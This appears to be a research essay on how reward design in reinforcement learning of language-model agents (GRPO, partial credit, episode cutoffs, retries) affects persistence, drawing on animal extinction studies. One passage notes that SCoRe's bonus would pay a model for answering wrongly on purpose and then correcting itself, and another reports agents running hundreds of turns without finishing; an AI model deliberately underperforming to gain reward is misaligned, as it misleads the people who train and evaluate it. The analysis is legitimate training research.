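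Choosing tasks of middling difficulty does change the mix of passes and failures. Suppose the model passes half of the tasks 2 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, so that 26 per cent of all episodes pass. With groups of eight, the easier tasks supply 87 per cent of the mixed groups, and the success rate in mixed groups is 45 per cent. Removing the harder tasks raises that rate to 50 per cent. A developer who kept replacing tasks as the model improved could hold the rate at 50 per cent throughout training, and the model would never go through a period of lean or nearly continuous reinforcement.

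According to Pu and colleagues, earlier work with the same simulated apps left out the hardest tasks because they seemed to harm training. Pu and colleagues kept those tasks, and the final score was 79.5 per cent. In a separate run without the tasks, it was 73.5 per cent, though they trained each version only once.

Selection can also remove tasks that are accidentally impossible. Yang and colleagues had a language model audit their tasks and reject any with requirements that the agent wasn't told about. The first audit accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and rated 3,251 as borderline. They then rewrote the instructions for 6,875 tasks and audited them again. An agent trained on tasks filtered this way gets little experience of tasks it can't complete, although its users may still give it such tasks.

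Partial credit replaces a rare large reward with frequent smaller ones. Hu and colleagues built each task from a hidden solution that included the correct result of every intermediate stage, so a program could score progress from 0 to 1 after every turn. The reward was a quarter of the final progress score, plus 1 for a pass. A pass therefore earned 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25.

To see what this changed, they ran one type of task, rebuilding a retail database, 192 times in 24 groups of eight, half with an untrained model and half with a trained one. Every episode scored 0 on the pass-or-fail check, but the progress scores ranged from 0.05 to 1 and differed within every group. In one group, an agent built the complete database but never submitted it, so it scored 0 on the pass-or-fail check like the others.

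However, partial credit can favour the agent that passes less often. Under Hu and colleagues' reward, an agent that passes 10 per cent of the time and nearly completes the task whenever it fails averages about 0.35. An agent that passes 20 per cent of the time but makes no progress when it fails averages about 0.25. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

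Yang and colleagues gave 1/20 of a point for each check passed. Half of their tasks had four checks or fewer, so a complete solution to one of those earned at most 0.2, while passing half the checks on a 20-check task earned 0.5. During training, the average reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.35, which is equivalent to going from five checks passed per episode to about seven.

This kind of reward can reinforce an agent for continuing even if it never finishes the task. In earlier experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably. In the main run, turns per training episode doubled from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the trained model averaged 94.4 turns, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning. On six tasks it failed to solve, it used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time. Rare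 reward probably doesn't explain this persistence, since the average episode passed several checks. But it is hard to say how much the partial credit contributed without a pass-or-fail run on the same tasks.

The timing of partial credit matters too. Hu and colleagues normally rewarded each turn for the progress it added. When they instead rewarded each turn for the total progress so far, more episodes ran out of space before the agent submitted its work.

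Even a small penalty can make a group with no successes affect training. In a second experiment on software bugs, Pu and colleagues scored a wrong fix 0 but gave −0.2 to an episode that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable fix. If 15 agents in a group submit wrong fixes and one submits nothing, the usual GRPO calculation gives the last one an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26, which trains the agent to submit something. An agent that correctly reported an impossible task without submitting a fix would get the same −0.2 as one that ran out of time.

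### Whether pass-or-fail reward is enough

Pu and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail reward can be enough for long tasks if groups are large. Their method, CANOPY, raised the success rate on the main test set of simulated-app tasks from 22.8 to 79.5 per cent. A version with partial credit reached 77.7 per cent, showing no visible benefit. Reducing the group size from 32 to eight lowered the result to 63.1 per cent, as the coverage formula would predict. But with smaller groups the model also had only a quarter as many episodes to learn from, and they did not test whether extra training would have closed the gap. In the experiment on software bugs, which used groups of 16, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent.

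Hu and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail reward gives too little training signal on long tasks, where untrained open models succeed about one time in ten or less. They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 18 computing and mathematics tasks that gave marks for partly correct work. Training with partial credit raised its average mark from 0.25 to 0.29, while training on pass-or-fail reward left it at 0.25. The number of tasks it fully solved at least once in five tries rose only from one to two with partial credit, and stayed at one with pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit also cut the computing time per update by nearly half, from 16.7 to 9.0 GPU-hours. A 27-billion-parameter model trained with partial credit improved from 9 to 14 per cent on one set of command-line tasks and from 4 to 10 per cent on a harder set.

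Yang and colleagues report the largest difference between pass-or-fail and partial-credit rewards. The pass-or-fail run improved from 43.8 to 47.2 per cent, and the partial-credit run from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent. But the partial-credit run also used different tasks and started from a model that had already learned from successful examples. Its critic was trained in advance, whereas the critic in the pass-or-fail run started untrained and made the advantages noisier for about half of the run. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

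The disagreement may come partly from different starting success rates. Pu and colleagues' model passed more than a fifth of its test episodes before training, so groups of 32 could include passes on many of the harder tasks. Hu and colleagues' database task produced no passes in 192 episodes. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a group of 32 would contain both passes and failures only about 3 per cent of the time, and raising that to 80 per cent would take groups of about 1,600 rollouts. Larger groups are reasonable when a few per cent of attempts pass, but impractical when almost none do.

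The two solutions also affect the schedule in opposite ways. With larger groups, more of the failures on hard tasks change the weights, while partial credit gives many of those failures some reward. Two developers could therefore start with the same model and tasks but train on quite different schedules.

### From lean to nearly continuous reward

The schedule also changes as the model improves. In Pu and colleagues' main run, all-fail groups disappeared within about the first ten of the 90 steps. By the end, the model passed more than 99 per cent of its training episodes, and in most groups every rollout passed. The hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups long after the easier ones had stopped.

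A model might pass a task 5 per cent of the time at first. With groups of 32 attempts, about four groups in five are then mixed, and attempts in those groups pass about 6 per cent of the time. When the model passes half the time, nearly every group is mixed. At 99 per cent, 72 per cent of groups contain only passes and leave the weights unchanged, and most of the others contain a single failure. The agent's attempts therefore eventually earn nearly continuous reward, but little of that reward affects the weights.

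The closest animal schedule is a random ratio schedule in which reward becomes more frequent, from one in 20 responses to almost every response. Since each task has its own prompt and success rate, the run as a whole resembles a multiple schedule, in which an animal alternates between several schedules, each with its own signal. Experimenters normally change reward in the opposite direction, starting with continuous reward and gradually making it rarer. The order in training is more like that in the experiments by Jenkins and Theios, where continuous reward followed partial reward.

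On a random-ratio schedule, though, a press that brings food is no different from one that doesn't, so the rat can't earn food more often by pressing better. An agent's successful attempts usually differ from its failures, and its success rate rises because training makes the successful actions more likely. Reward stays rare longest on the tasks that are hardest for the model to learn. If an agent later persists more on tasks like these, the cause could be the lean schedule or the difficulty of the tasks.

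## Failures followed by success within one episode

In Capaldi's sequential theory, a rat learns to persist when it remembers some failures, runs again and finds food. An agent can go through the same sequence within one episode. Each failed test leaves an error message in the context, which the model reads before deciding whether to try again. The context doesn't include failures from other rollouts or earlier stages of training.

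*Learning to Correct* (2026) uses a simple form of this sequence. The model may attempt a problem up to a fixed number of times, K, and an automatic check passes or fails each attempt. After a failure, the program adds the wrong answer and the verdict to the text, and the model tries again. The episode ends at the first pass or after K failures. If K is 5, one possible episode is N N N N R, in the notation used earlier for rats. An agent that always passes on its first attempt, like a continuously rewarded rat, never gets a reward for continuing after a failure.

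The match with partial reinforcement isn't exact, since no reward is due when a test fails mid-episode, and the agent's weights change only after the episode ends.

### Four failed tests and a pass

Suppose a coding agent edits a file and runs the tests four times, and the tests fail each time. After the fifth edit they pass, and the work also passes the final check. The other seven rollouts in the group never pass, and each fails the tests ten times before its budget runs out.

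*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for training agents over several turns, applies GRPO's single advantage to every token of the episode. When one rollout in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. In the passing episode, the agent failed the test four times and chose to edit and rerun after each failure. Training therefore strengthens that choice four times, with one, two, three and then four failures in the preceding text.

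A rat would learn less than an agent from four failures followed by a success. In Capaldi's theory, food after four unrewarded runs turns the memory of four failures into a signal to run. The rat also ran after one, two and three failures, but those runs ended without food. The agent's final pass credits all four retries, including the three that failed.

Training with a critic would give the five attempts unequal credit, because the critic's prediction of the reward should fall as failures accumulate. The table uses hypothetical predictions that fall from 0.12 to 0.02, and takes the advantage to be the final reward minus the prediction. It compares the passing episode with the first five attempts of an episode that never passes.

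| Failed test runs already in the text | GRPO, episode passes | GRPO, episode fails | Critic, episode passes | Critic, episode fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.12 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.93 | −0.07 |
| 3 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.96 | −0.04 |
| 4 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.98 | −0.02 |

With a critic, the latest retry gets the most credit if the episode passes. Li and colleagues' credit-tracing method would probably identify the edit that fixed the bug. But the method adds its correction to the shared advantage instead of replacing that advantage, so the failed retries would still get some credit.

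An episode that fails until the budget ends contains more retries than one that passes partway through. Ten failed test runs include nine retries, each with an advantage of −0.38 under GRPO. The seven failing rollouts together contain 63 retries with a total advantage of −23.8, compared with +10.6 for the four retries in the passing rollout. If every action counts equally, this group as a whole weakens the tendency to retry.

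That doesn't teach the agent to give up, though. No rollout in this group stopped early, and any that did would have received the same −0.38.

### Why stopping never wins

The simpler explanation of persistence is that stopping earns nothing. After a failed test, an agent that stops scores 0, while one that continues scores v on average, where v is its probability of eventually passing. Continuing is therefore never worse than stopping, and it is better whenever v is above 0, whether the agent passes 2 per cent of its tasks or 90 per cent.

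The weight updates lead to the same result, even when most retries fail. Take an agent that goes on after a failed test 80 per cent of the time, and assume that going on from this point leads to a pass 10 per cent of the time. With a baseline of 0.125, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the average advantage is −0.025 for going on and −0.125 for stopping. In the simplified update used earlier, the two cases change the model's score for going on as follows:

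- When it goes on, the score changes by −0.025 × 0.2. This happens 80 per cent of the time, so it contributes −0.004 on average.
- When it stops, the score changes by +0.125 × 0.8. This happens 20 per cent of the time, so it contributes +0.020.

The total is +0.016, so the agent becomes more likely to go on. If q is the current probability of going on, the general result is

average change = q(1 − q)v

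The change doesn't depend on the baseline and is never negative. On an impossible task, v is 0 and the penalties for going on and for stopping cancel, so training on it makes the agent neither more nor less likely to go on. Training on any task the agent has some chance of passing makes it more likely to go on. An agent that can't tell a hopeless task from a hard one may therefore keep trying at both.

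This is the main rival to the partial reinforcement account. The success rate affects v, and so how fast the agent learns to go on, but it doesn't change the direction of learning. The equation doesn't depend on memories of nonreward, frustration, or a contrast between partial and continuous reward. The push to go on also fades as q approaches 1, because there are then very few stops to compare with the agent's other choices.

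The argument still holds under discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives, because a late pass is still worth more than 0. Dividing each rollout's update by its length strengthens the argument, because an early stop then gets a larger penalty per token than a long failure. The result can reverse if each step carries a penalty that outweighs the chance of passing, or if the developer rewards the agent for stopping, which a later section discusses.

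In some training setups, the agent can't choose to stop. In *Learning to Correct*, an episode ends only when an attempt passes or the agent has used its last permitted attempt. An agent trained this way learns how to use another attempt but gets no practice deciding whether to make one.

### Training that builds in several attempts

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Google's Gemini models two attempts at each problem. After the first answer, they told the model that there might be an error and that it should correct any it found, but not whether the answer was wrong. Before training, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second.

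Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer made both answers better but did not increase the improvement from the first to the second, as the model learned to leave its first answer unchanged. Kumar and colleagues explain that the model could do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct its first answer or by giving the best first answer it could and then repeating it. Only learning to correct its first answer would help it fix mistakes on new problems.

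The SCoRe method therefore has two stages. Stage one trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write, so that the two don't become copies of each other. Stage two trains both answers and gives the second a bonus equal to a constant α times the difference between their rewards.

If α is 2, a failure followed by a pass earns 3 in total, two passes earn 2, two failures earn 0 and a pass followed by a failure earns −1. The model would therefore earn the most by getting its first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. There is no sign that it learned to do this, since accuracy on the first attempt was 60.0 per cent both with and without the bonus.

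| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on one attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

After training, the model corrected 14.5 per cent of its wrong first answers, up from 9.5 per cent. More of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8 per cent of all problems before training and 1.4 per cent afterwards. On a programming test, a different Gemini model trained with SCoRe scored 52.4 per cent on the first attempt and 64.6 per cent on the second.

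Kumar and colleagues also measured how much of the text changed between a model's first and second answers, and how often the model proposed a different final answer. These measures can distinguish a real second attempt from a repeat, which accuracy alone can't do.

In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics questions, with a random limit of one to five attempts per question. After a wrong answer, they told the model that the answer was wrong, that it should try alternatives, and how many attempts it had left. A correct answer on any attempt earned +1, with no deduction for the attempts already used.

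This model averaged 45.6 per cent on five mathematics tests with one attempt. A second attempt raised the score to 52.5 per cent, so the model corrected about 13 per cent of its wrong answers. A comparison model trained on single attempts improved only from 42.3 to 43.2 per cent, correcting less than 2 per cent. Both models received feedback that their first answer was wrong, so the first model's larger improvement depended on having learned to use that feedback.

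Most of the benefit came from the first retry. Allowing four attempts instead of two raised the score only from 52.5 to 53.8 per cent. A fourth attempt with a small chance of success was still worth making under this reward, because it carried no penalty. Declining to answer could even score lower than answering wrongly, since a wrong answer in the required format scored −0.5 and any other response that wasn't correct scored −1.

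In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, a model whose first attempt scores below a threshold writes a reflection on how to improve, then tries again with the reflection in its context. The reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt, so training favours reflections that lead to success. The gains were largest on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the models had to play without being told the rules. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged a reward of 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.06 after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model gained much less, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.04. On a task where the models searched for answers to questions, the gains were 0.11 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one.

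The method also trains the model to give its successful second answers on the first attempt, with the reflection removed from the text. This part of the training gives no credit for continuing after a failure, so it could improve an agent without making it more persistent.

The three studies either fixed the number of attempts in advance or used the training program to control when the model could try again. They show that training can make a second attempt more useful. They did not test whether a model would stop trying if it had the choice, or after how many failures.

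### Cutting off episodes that have stalled

Some developers end a training episode early when the agent stops making progress. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden answer by asking questions. In one task it guesses a number and learns how many digits are right, and in another it works out a film viewer's tastes. If the agent's beliefs about the answer drift too far from the truth, its questions become repetitive or uninformative, and it may not recover.

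A method called T3 cuts off the rest of an episode when it detects signs of a stall, using a different rule for each task. In the number game, it ends the episode as soon as the agent guesses a number that earlier feedback has already ruled out. When the agent has to identify hidden logic circuits, it ends the episode after three questions in a row that eliminate no candidates. In a puzzle game with yes-or-no questions, it does so after five consecutive answers of "unknown".

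Zou and colleagues report gains of up to 30 points and token savings of up to 34 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO, accuracy on the number game rose from 61.3 to 91.4 per cent. With GSPO, accuracy at recommending films rose from 14.7 to 55.7 per cent, which is more than the reported maximum. But in ten of the 18 comparisons the difference was less than four points, so the benefit depends heavily on the task and the training method.

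They attribute the gains to the credit that early actions receive. An agent might ask three good questions and then stall until its turns run out. The final reward of 0 can count against the good questions as well as the stalled turns. In training with a critic, the early parts of failed episodes got lower advantages when the program left the stalled turns in, and the effect grew as the turn limit rose from six to 15.

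Zou and colleagues also give a proof, for methods with a critic, that a long stall can turn the credit for early actions negative. The conclusion follows only if the predicted reward falls during the stall by more than the number of steps between the early action and the stall, which is at least 1. But the proof also assumes that predictions lie between 0 and 1, so they can't fall by more than 1 and the condition can't be met. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. The explanation also fits GRPO less well, because GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage.

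Even ending episodes at random helped when the chance was low. On the circuit task, a 10 per cent chance of ending at each step raised accuracy from 61.7 to 69.0 per cent, but a 20 per cent chance lowered it to 57.5 and a 50 per cent chance to 13.2. The rule based on three uninformative questions reached 77.8 per cent. The last part of a long episode can therefore harm training, but cutting too early also removes attempts the agent would have learned from.

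When a stalled agent eventually passes by luck, ordinary training credits every action in the stall. If the program cuts off long stalls before that can happen, the agent gets no credit for sitting through them. The cutoff matters for persistence because it limits, in Capaldi's terms, the length of the failure runs that end in reward.

A limit based only on the number of failures would also remove useful persistence. If the program had cut off the coding agent after three failed tests, it would never have reached its fifth edit. All eight rollouts would have scored 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Zou and colleagues instead use rules based mostly on lack of progress. A wrong guess that rules out half the remaining numbers counts as progress, so an agent can fail repeatedly and still continue.

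Because the program ends the episode, T3 doesn't teach the agent to stop. It also removes the stalled actions from the weight update, so training no longer penalises them directly. An agent trained this way might still repeat unproductive actions when nothing ends the episode. The reported gains are in accuracy, which doesn't measure how long the trained agent would continue on a task it could not solve.

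### Repeating, varying and diagnosing

In the first of its four retries, the coding agent might have rerun the tests after a meaningless edit. In the next two it might have guessed at the fault, and in the last it might have read the error message and traced the cause. All four retries get the same advantage from the final pass, so on its own, this episode strengthens repeating and guessing as much as diagnosing.

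Over many episodes, training can distinguish between kinds of retry, because those that lead to passes more often get more credit on average. Repeating an unchanged attempt until it works is the kind most like pressing a lever. It never helps if the test always gives the same result for the same code, but it sometimes works if the test is unreliable, and training will then give it some credit.

The information available to the model affects which behaviour is rewarded. Chung and colleagues note that in SCoRe's setting the model has a strong incentive to repeat its first answer, because it isn't told whether that answer was right. In their own setting, the model is told that its answer was wrong, and repeating it brings no reward. Two training runs could therefore allow the same number of attempts and still reinforce opposite habits.

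*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* compares retrying with diagnosing more directly. One version replaced the written reflection with the full record of the first attempt and a general instruction to do better. The smaller model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.59 on Sokoban and from 0.94 to 0.60 on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid safely. Ordinary reinforcement learning had reached 0.86 on Frozen Lake with the same model. The larger model still did better on Frozen Lake with a plain retry than with ordinary training (0.54 versus 0.39). A written record of failure can be useful, but these models usually learned more when they also had to work out what to change.

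Training can also make behaviour more repetitive. In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues found that models often improved at first and then collapsed into fixed phrases and patterns of reasoning, which they call the "Echo Trap". Before the collapse, rewards for different rollouts of the same task often became more alike. Training only on the tasks with the most varied results delayed or prevented the collapse. However, their main example of repetitive reasoning comes from a single-turn task, where the model couldn't retry anything. It shows that training can reduce variety between episodes, which is different from repeating a failed action within one.

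Unproductive loops remain common in newer models. *Beyond Memory* (2026) found that agents' beliefs had stopped making progress in 74 per cent of Kimi-K3's episodes and 53 per cent of GLM-5.3's on one benchmark. On all four benchmarks tested, instructions aimed at the particular kind of stall led to better results than a general prompt to recover, although these instructions guided the agent during use and did not change its weights. Stronger models generally got stuck less often, but Kimi-K3 was more accurate than GLM-5.3 on the benchmark where it got stuck more.

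## What each explanation predicts for a trained agent and how to test it

A rat responds less and less during extinction because it is still learning, whereas an agent's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The agent's extinction curve is therefore set before it starts an impossible task, and its chance of continuing after one, five or fifty failures depends only on the text in its context at that point.

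Because a trained agent's weights are fixed, only some explanations of the partial reinforcement effect can apply to it. In Seitz and colleagues' model, responding declines because inhibition grows with each unrewarded response during extinction, which can't happen with fixed weights. Nevin's equation describes a decline that can build up over several sessions, but an agent starts each episode afresh. Other explanations can still apply if training left the agent with something it can use during a run of failures, such as an estimate of how many failures usually come before a success.

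Fixed weights also make an agent easier to test than a rat, because a researcher can show a model the same failures repeatedly without changing it. Extinction changes a rat, so its first extinction can't be repeated. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote openings of a puzzle game in which the familiar tool had already failed between zero and three times, with 100 versions for each combination of rule and number of failures. They calculated the exact probability that the model would use each tool next. Because they gave a model the same openings before and after reinforcement learning, any change in its choices came from the training.

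### When training continues but reward stops

A training run that continues after its tasks stop giving rewards is closer to extinction in animals, and the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a learner has a single response, whose strength changes by r − b each time it responds. Here r is the reward and b is the baseline, a running average of past rewards that moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward after every trial. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) described this kind of baseline as one option for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method.

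Once reward stops, r is 0. The response loses b in strength on the first trial, (1 − α)b on the second, and so on, for a total of

b + (1 − α)b + (1 − α)²b + … = b/α

If α is 0.125, the total is 8 for a learner that used to earn a reward of 1 every time, and 1.6 for one that earned it 20 per cent of the time. Extinction therefore pushes the continuously rewarded learner down five times as much. This difference can produce the partial reinforcement extinction effect without any memory of particular outcomes, any frustration or any detection that the situation has changed.

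They show it only if both respond equally strongly when reward stops. If the baseline b starts at 0, rewards exceed it early in training, so the same sum is then a gain for both learners. The continuously rewarded learner gains 8 and later loses 8, while the partially rewarded one gains 1.6 and later loses 1.6, so both end where they began. Starting b at the true success rate avoids this early gain.

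The sum also assumes that the learner changes only when it responds. In agent training, the program scores rollouts that stop early too, using the same baseline. When nothing passes, the penalties for continuing and stopping cancel on average, as they did for the retrying agent in the previous section. Williams's main theorem implies the same result, because the average update follows the slope of expected reward, and that slope is zero when nothing earns reward.

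The score for continuing can still drift in a single run. An agent that continues 99 per cent of the time has about a four-in-five chance of never stopping in its first 20 trials. In such a run, its score for continuing would fall by about 0.07 after continuous reward and 0.015 after 20 per cent reward, before multiplying by the step size. Over many runs, large increases in the few that include a stop would balance these small losses. A learner without memory can therefore show the effect, but an agent choosing between continuing and stopping would show it only weakly and by chance.

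Some language-model training uses running baselines. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) keep an estimate of the success rate for every prompt and sample one rollout at a time instead of a group. They set the first estimate from a few trial samples and discount older results faster when the model has changed more. In *SPO++*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for agents doing household tasks in a text-based world. In their version, old results lose an eighth of their weight with each new version of the model, which corresponds to an α of about 0.125. They tested models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and measured how fast the models learned, but not their persistence.

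Xu and Ding's method of choosing prompts would also complicate an extinction phase. The program chooses each prompt with probability proportional to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the prompt's estimated success rate. A task that the model never passes would come up only one-eleventh as often as a task it passes half the time, so the model would make few failed attempts at it.

The program also subtracts the average advantage of the whole batch and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the agent used to pass half the tasks in a batch every time and the other half 20 per cent of the time, and now fails them all. This adjustment changes the advantages from −1 and −0.2 to −1 and +1. The program would discourage whatever the agent did on the formerly easy tasks and reinforce whatever it did on the hard ones, including stopping, if that is what it did.

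With a group baseline, none of this happens, because the advantages are all zero when every attempt in a group fails. Two agents trained at success rates of 20 and 95 per cent would both keep their existing tendency to continue, unless other terms in the update changed it.

Researchers also debate the baseline's role in animal learning. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) argued in *Value-free reinforcement learning* that policy gradient models explain some behavioural and neural findings more simply than models in which an animal compares the learned values of its actions. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* offers some support, since a REINFORCE-type model fitted the behaviour of nine mice learning to collect rewards more closely than did a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters.

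Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy gradient methods still need an estimate of value to learn, because they have to measure how successful an action was. In basic versions, the learner discards this estimate after each episode. It also discards a group average, but it keeps a running baseline, which can carry the history of reward into extinction. A learner may therefore be able to act without stored values but still need one to show the effect.

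Fox and Loewenstein also warn against drawing conclusions from tasks in which every choice brings an immediate reward. In longer tasks, an action can have a high value without being rewarded immediately, as when a failed edit leads to a later fix. The single-response learner above is therefore a better model of whole episodes than of retries within an episode.

### Predictions for fixed weights

Most explanations of the effect don't specify how they would apply to an agent whose weights no longer change, so the table gives one reading of each. "Longer" and "shorter" refer to how long the agent continues on an impossible task. The last row is the rival account from the previous section, in which agents continue because stopping is never rewarded.

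| Explanation | Lower success rate in training | Longer failure runs that end in a pass | Easy tasks after hard ones, instead of before | Variety of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rewards | Longer, in proportion | No further effect | Shorter, if recent success counts most | No prediction |
| Frustration | Longer, if passes still often follow failures | No separate effect | Shorter, because early failures would not disappoint | Persistence spreads to other methods |
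| Sequential memory | No effect if the failure runs are the same | Longer | No effect | Repeats what used to follow failures |
| Behavioural momentum | Longer or shorter, depending on the constants | No effect | No effect | No prediction |
| Hidden states | Longer, because failure looks normal | Longer, up to about the longest run in training | Little effect, if the agent still recognises the harder situation | New methods once failure looks abnormal |
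| Inhibitory associations | Less willing to start, but no slower decline | No effect | No effect | Avoids the response that failed |
| Stopping never paid | No lasting effect, though slower to develop | Longer | Little effect | Favours the kinds of retry that led to passes |

An agent that passes fewer episodes also tends to have longer runs of failures before each pass, so a simple comparison of easy and hard training could support several explanations at once. Changing the success rate while keeping the failure runs the same would separate the explanation based on sequential memory from the one based on expected rewards.

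The order of tasks is less useful for telling the explanations apart. If persistence survives a final stretch of easy tasks, the result will resemble the experiments by Jenkins and Theios. But the explanation that agents persist because stopping goes unrewarded also predicts this result, since an agent that passes on its first attempt doesn't have to decide whether to continue after a failure.

The animal theories usually aren't detailed enough to predict variety in behavior. *Affective–associative two-process theory* suggests a specific prediction, because in its model an expectation of no reward can become linked to a particular response. Suppose an agent learns to use one tool on tasks that nearly always pass and another on tasks that rarely do. When everything fails, it should switch to the tool from the rarely passed tasks, even if that tool is no more suitable. An agent looking for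 a better method would not favor that tool.

### When stopping makes sense

An agent trained on hard tasks may have good reason to continue longer. Suppose it believes that 10 per cent of tasks are impossible, and that each attempt at a solvable task succeeds with probability p. After n failures, the probability that the task is impossible is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − p)^n)

If half of all attempts at solvable tasks succeed, this probability reaches 90 per cent after 7 failures. If 2 per cent succeed, it takes 218 failures. By this standard, an agent that stops after 100 retries has continued far too long in the first case and stopped too early in the second.

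The agent's initial belief about how many tasks are impossible matters less than the success rate on solvable ones. Suppose it starts out thinking half of all tasks are impossible. If attempts at solvable tasks succeed 50 per cent of the time, it needs 4 failures in a row to be 90 per cent confident that a task is impossible. If they succeed 2 per cent of the time, it needs 109. An agent that starts out thinking only 10 per cent of tasks are impossible needs 218 failures at the 2 per cent rate. If half the solvable tasks have the 50 per cent rate and half the 2 per cent rate, it still needs 184, because the early failures mostly rule out the easier kind.

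Even when an agent is confident that a task is impossible, another attempt may be worth making if the penalty for it is small enough. If a pass is worth 1 and each attempt carries a fixed penalty, the agent should stop when the chance that its next attempt will pass falls below that penalty. Each failure lowers that chance, so an attempt that isn't worth making now will not become worthwhile later. The table applies this rule at two penalties, again starting from a 10 per cent chance that the task is impossible.

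| Success per attempt on solvable tasks | Failures for 90 per cent confidence | Failures before stopping, at a cost of 0.005 | Failures before stopping, at a cost of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 20% | 20 | 27 | 20 |
| 10% | 42 | 49 | 35 |
| 5% | 86 | 86 | 51 |
| 2% | 218 | 164 | 0 |

At the higher penalty per attempt, an agent used to a 2 per cent success rate should not start, because its first attempt has only a 1.8 per cent chance of passing. Rare success therefore justifies long persistence only when the penalty is small. A plain pass-or-fail reward has no penalty for attempts, so the rule never gives the agent a reason to stop.

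Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues use a formula of the same form. In their game, the familiar tool normally works 80 per cent of the time, but in 5 per cent of cases the obstacle has changed and only another tool will work. An ideal player's estimate of the chance that the obstacle has changed rises to 21, 57 and 87 per cent after one, two and three failures. Switching tools becomes the better choice when that chance reaches about 44 per cent, so the player should switch after the familiar tool fails twice. The player can switch before being 90 per cent sure because it has a good alternative.

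These calculations treat attempts as independent, so only attempts that differ in some relevant way should count. A clear error message can also be stronger evidence than a hundred failures. For example, if it shows that a required file does not exist and the agent cannot create it, the agent can stop immediately.

The formula uses the success rate per attempt, whereas training statistics usually give the rate per episode. An agent with ten independent attempts per episode and a 2 per cent chance on each would pass about 18 per cent of its episodes. Using 18 per cent in the formula would make the agent stop much too soon.

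### One base model and six reward histories

Researchers could decide between the explanations by training copies of one base model with different reward histories, then testing them on impossible tasks with their weights fixed. The simplest version would train some copies on tasks they usually pass and others on tasks they usually fail, but the harder tasks would also teach different skills and require more attempts. A better-controlled version would train every copy on the same tasks and withhold some rewards at random.

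Suppose the researchers choose tasks that the model solves half the time, and keep replacing them so that this rate stays roughly constant. They could then train copies under six conditions:

| Condition | Reward and feedback | Episodes | Rewarded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short full pay | Every correct solution earns 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Long full pay | Every correct solution earns 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
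| Hidden withholding | Four in five correct solutions score 0, without the agent seeing this | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures before passes | The test tool wrongly rejects correct work one to eight times, then accepts it | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures without passes | The same number of wrong rejections, all in episodes that score 0 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| No choice to stop | As in failures before passes, but the program always orders the next attempt | 4,000 | 2,000 |

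The two full-reward conditions serve the same purpose as the two comparison groups in the pigeon runway experiment. One gives its copies as many rewards as the hidden-withholding copies get, and the other gives them as much practice. If withholding rewards affects agents the way partial reward affects animals, the hidden-withholding copies should persist longer than the copies in either full-reward condition.

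Research on faulty checkers gives a reason to expect no difference. Withholding a reward for a correct answer is equivalent to a false negative from the checker. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research, checker errors under a group baseline multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Rejecting four in five correct solutions therefore leaves a fifth of the signal per episode, and training for five times as many episodes restores the total. On average, the hidden-withholding copies should get the same total signal as the copies trained for fewer episodes with every correct solution rewarded.

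*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of GRPO and experiments on programming tasks. As long as correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to earn a reward, reward errors mainly slow learning. A lasting difference in persistence between equally skilled copies would therefore be hard to explain by ordinary GRPO learning.

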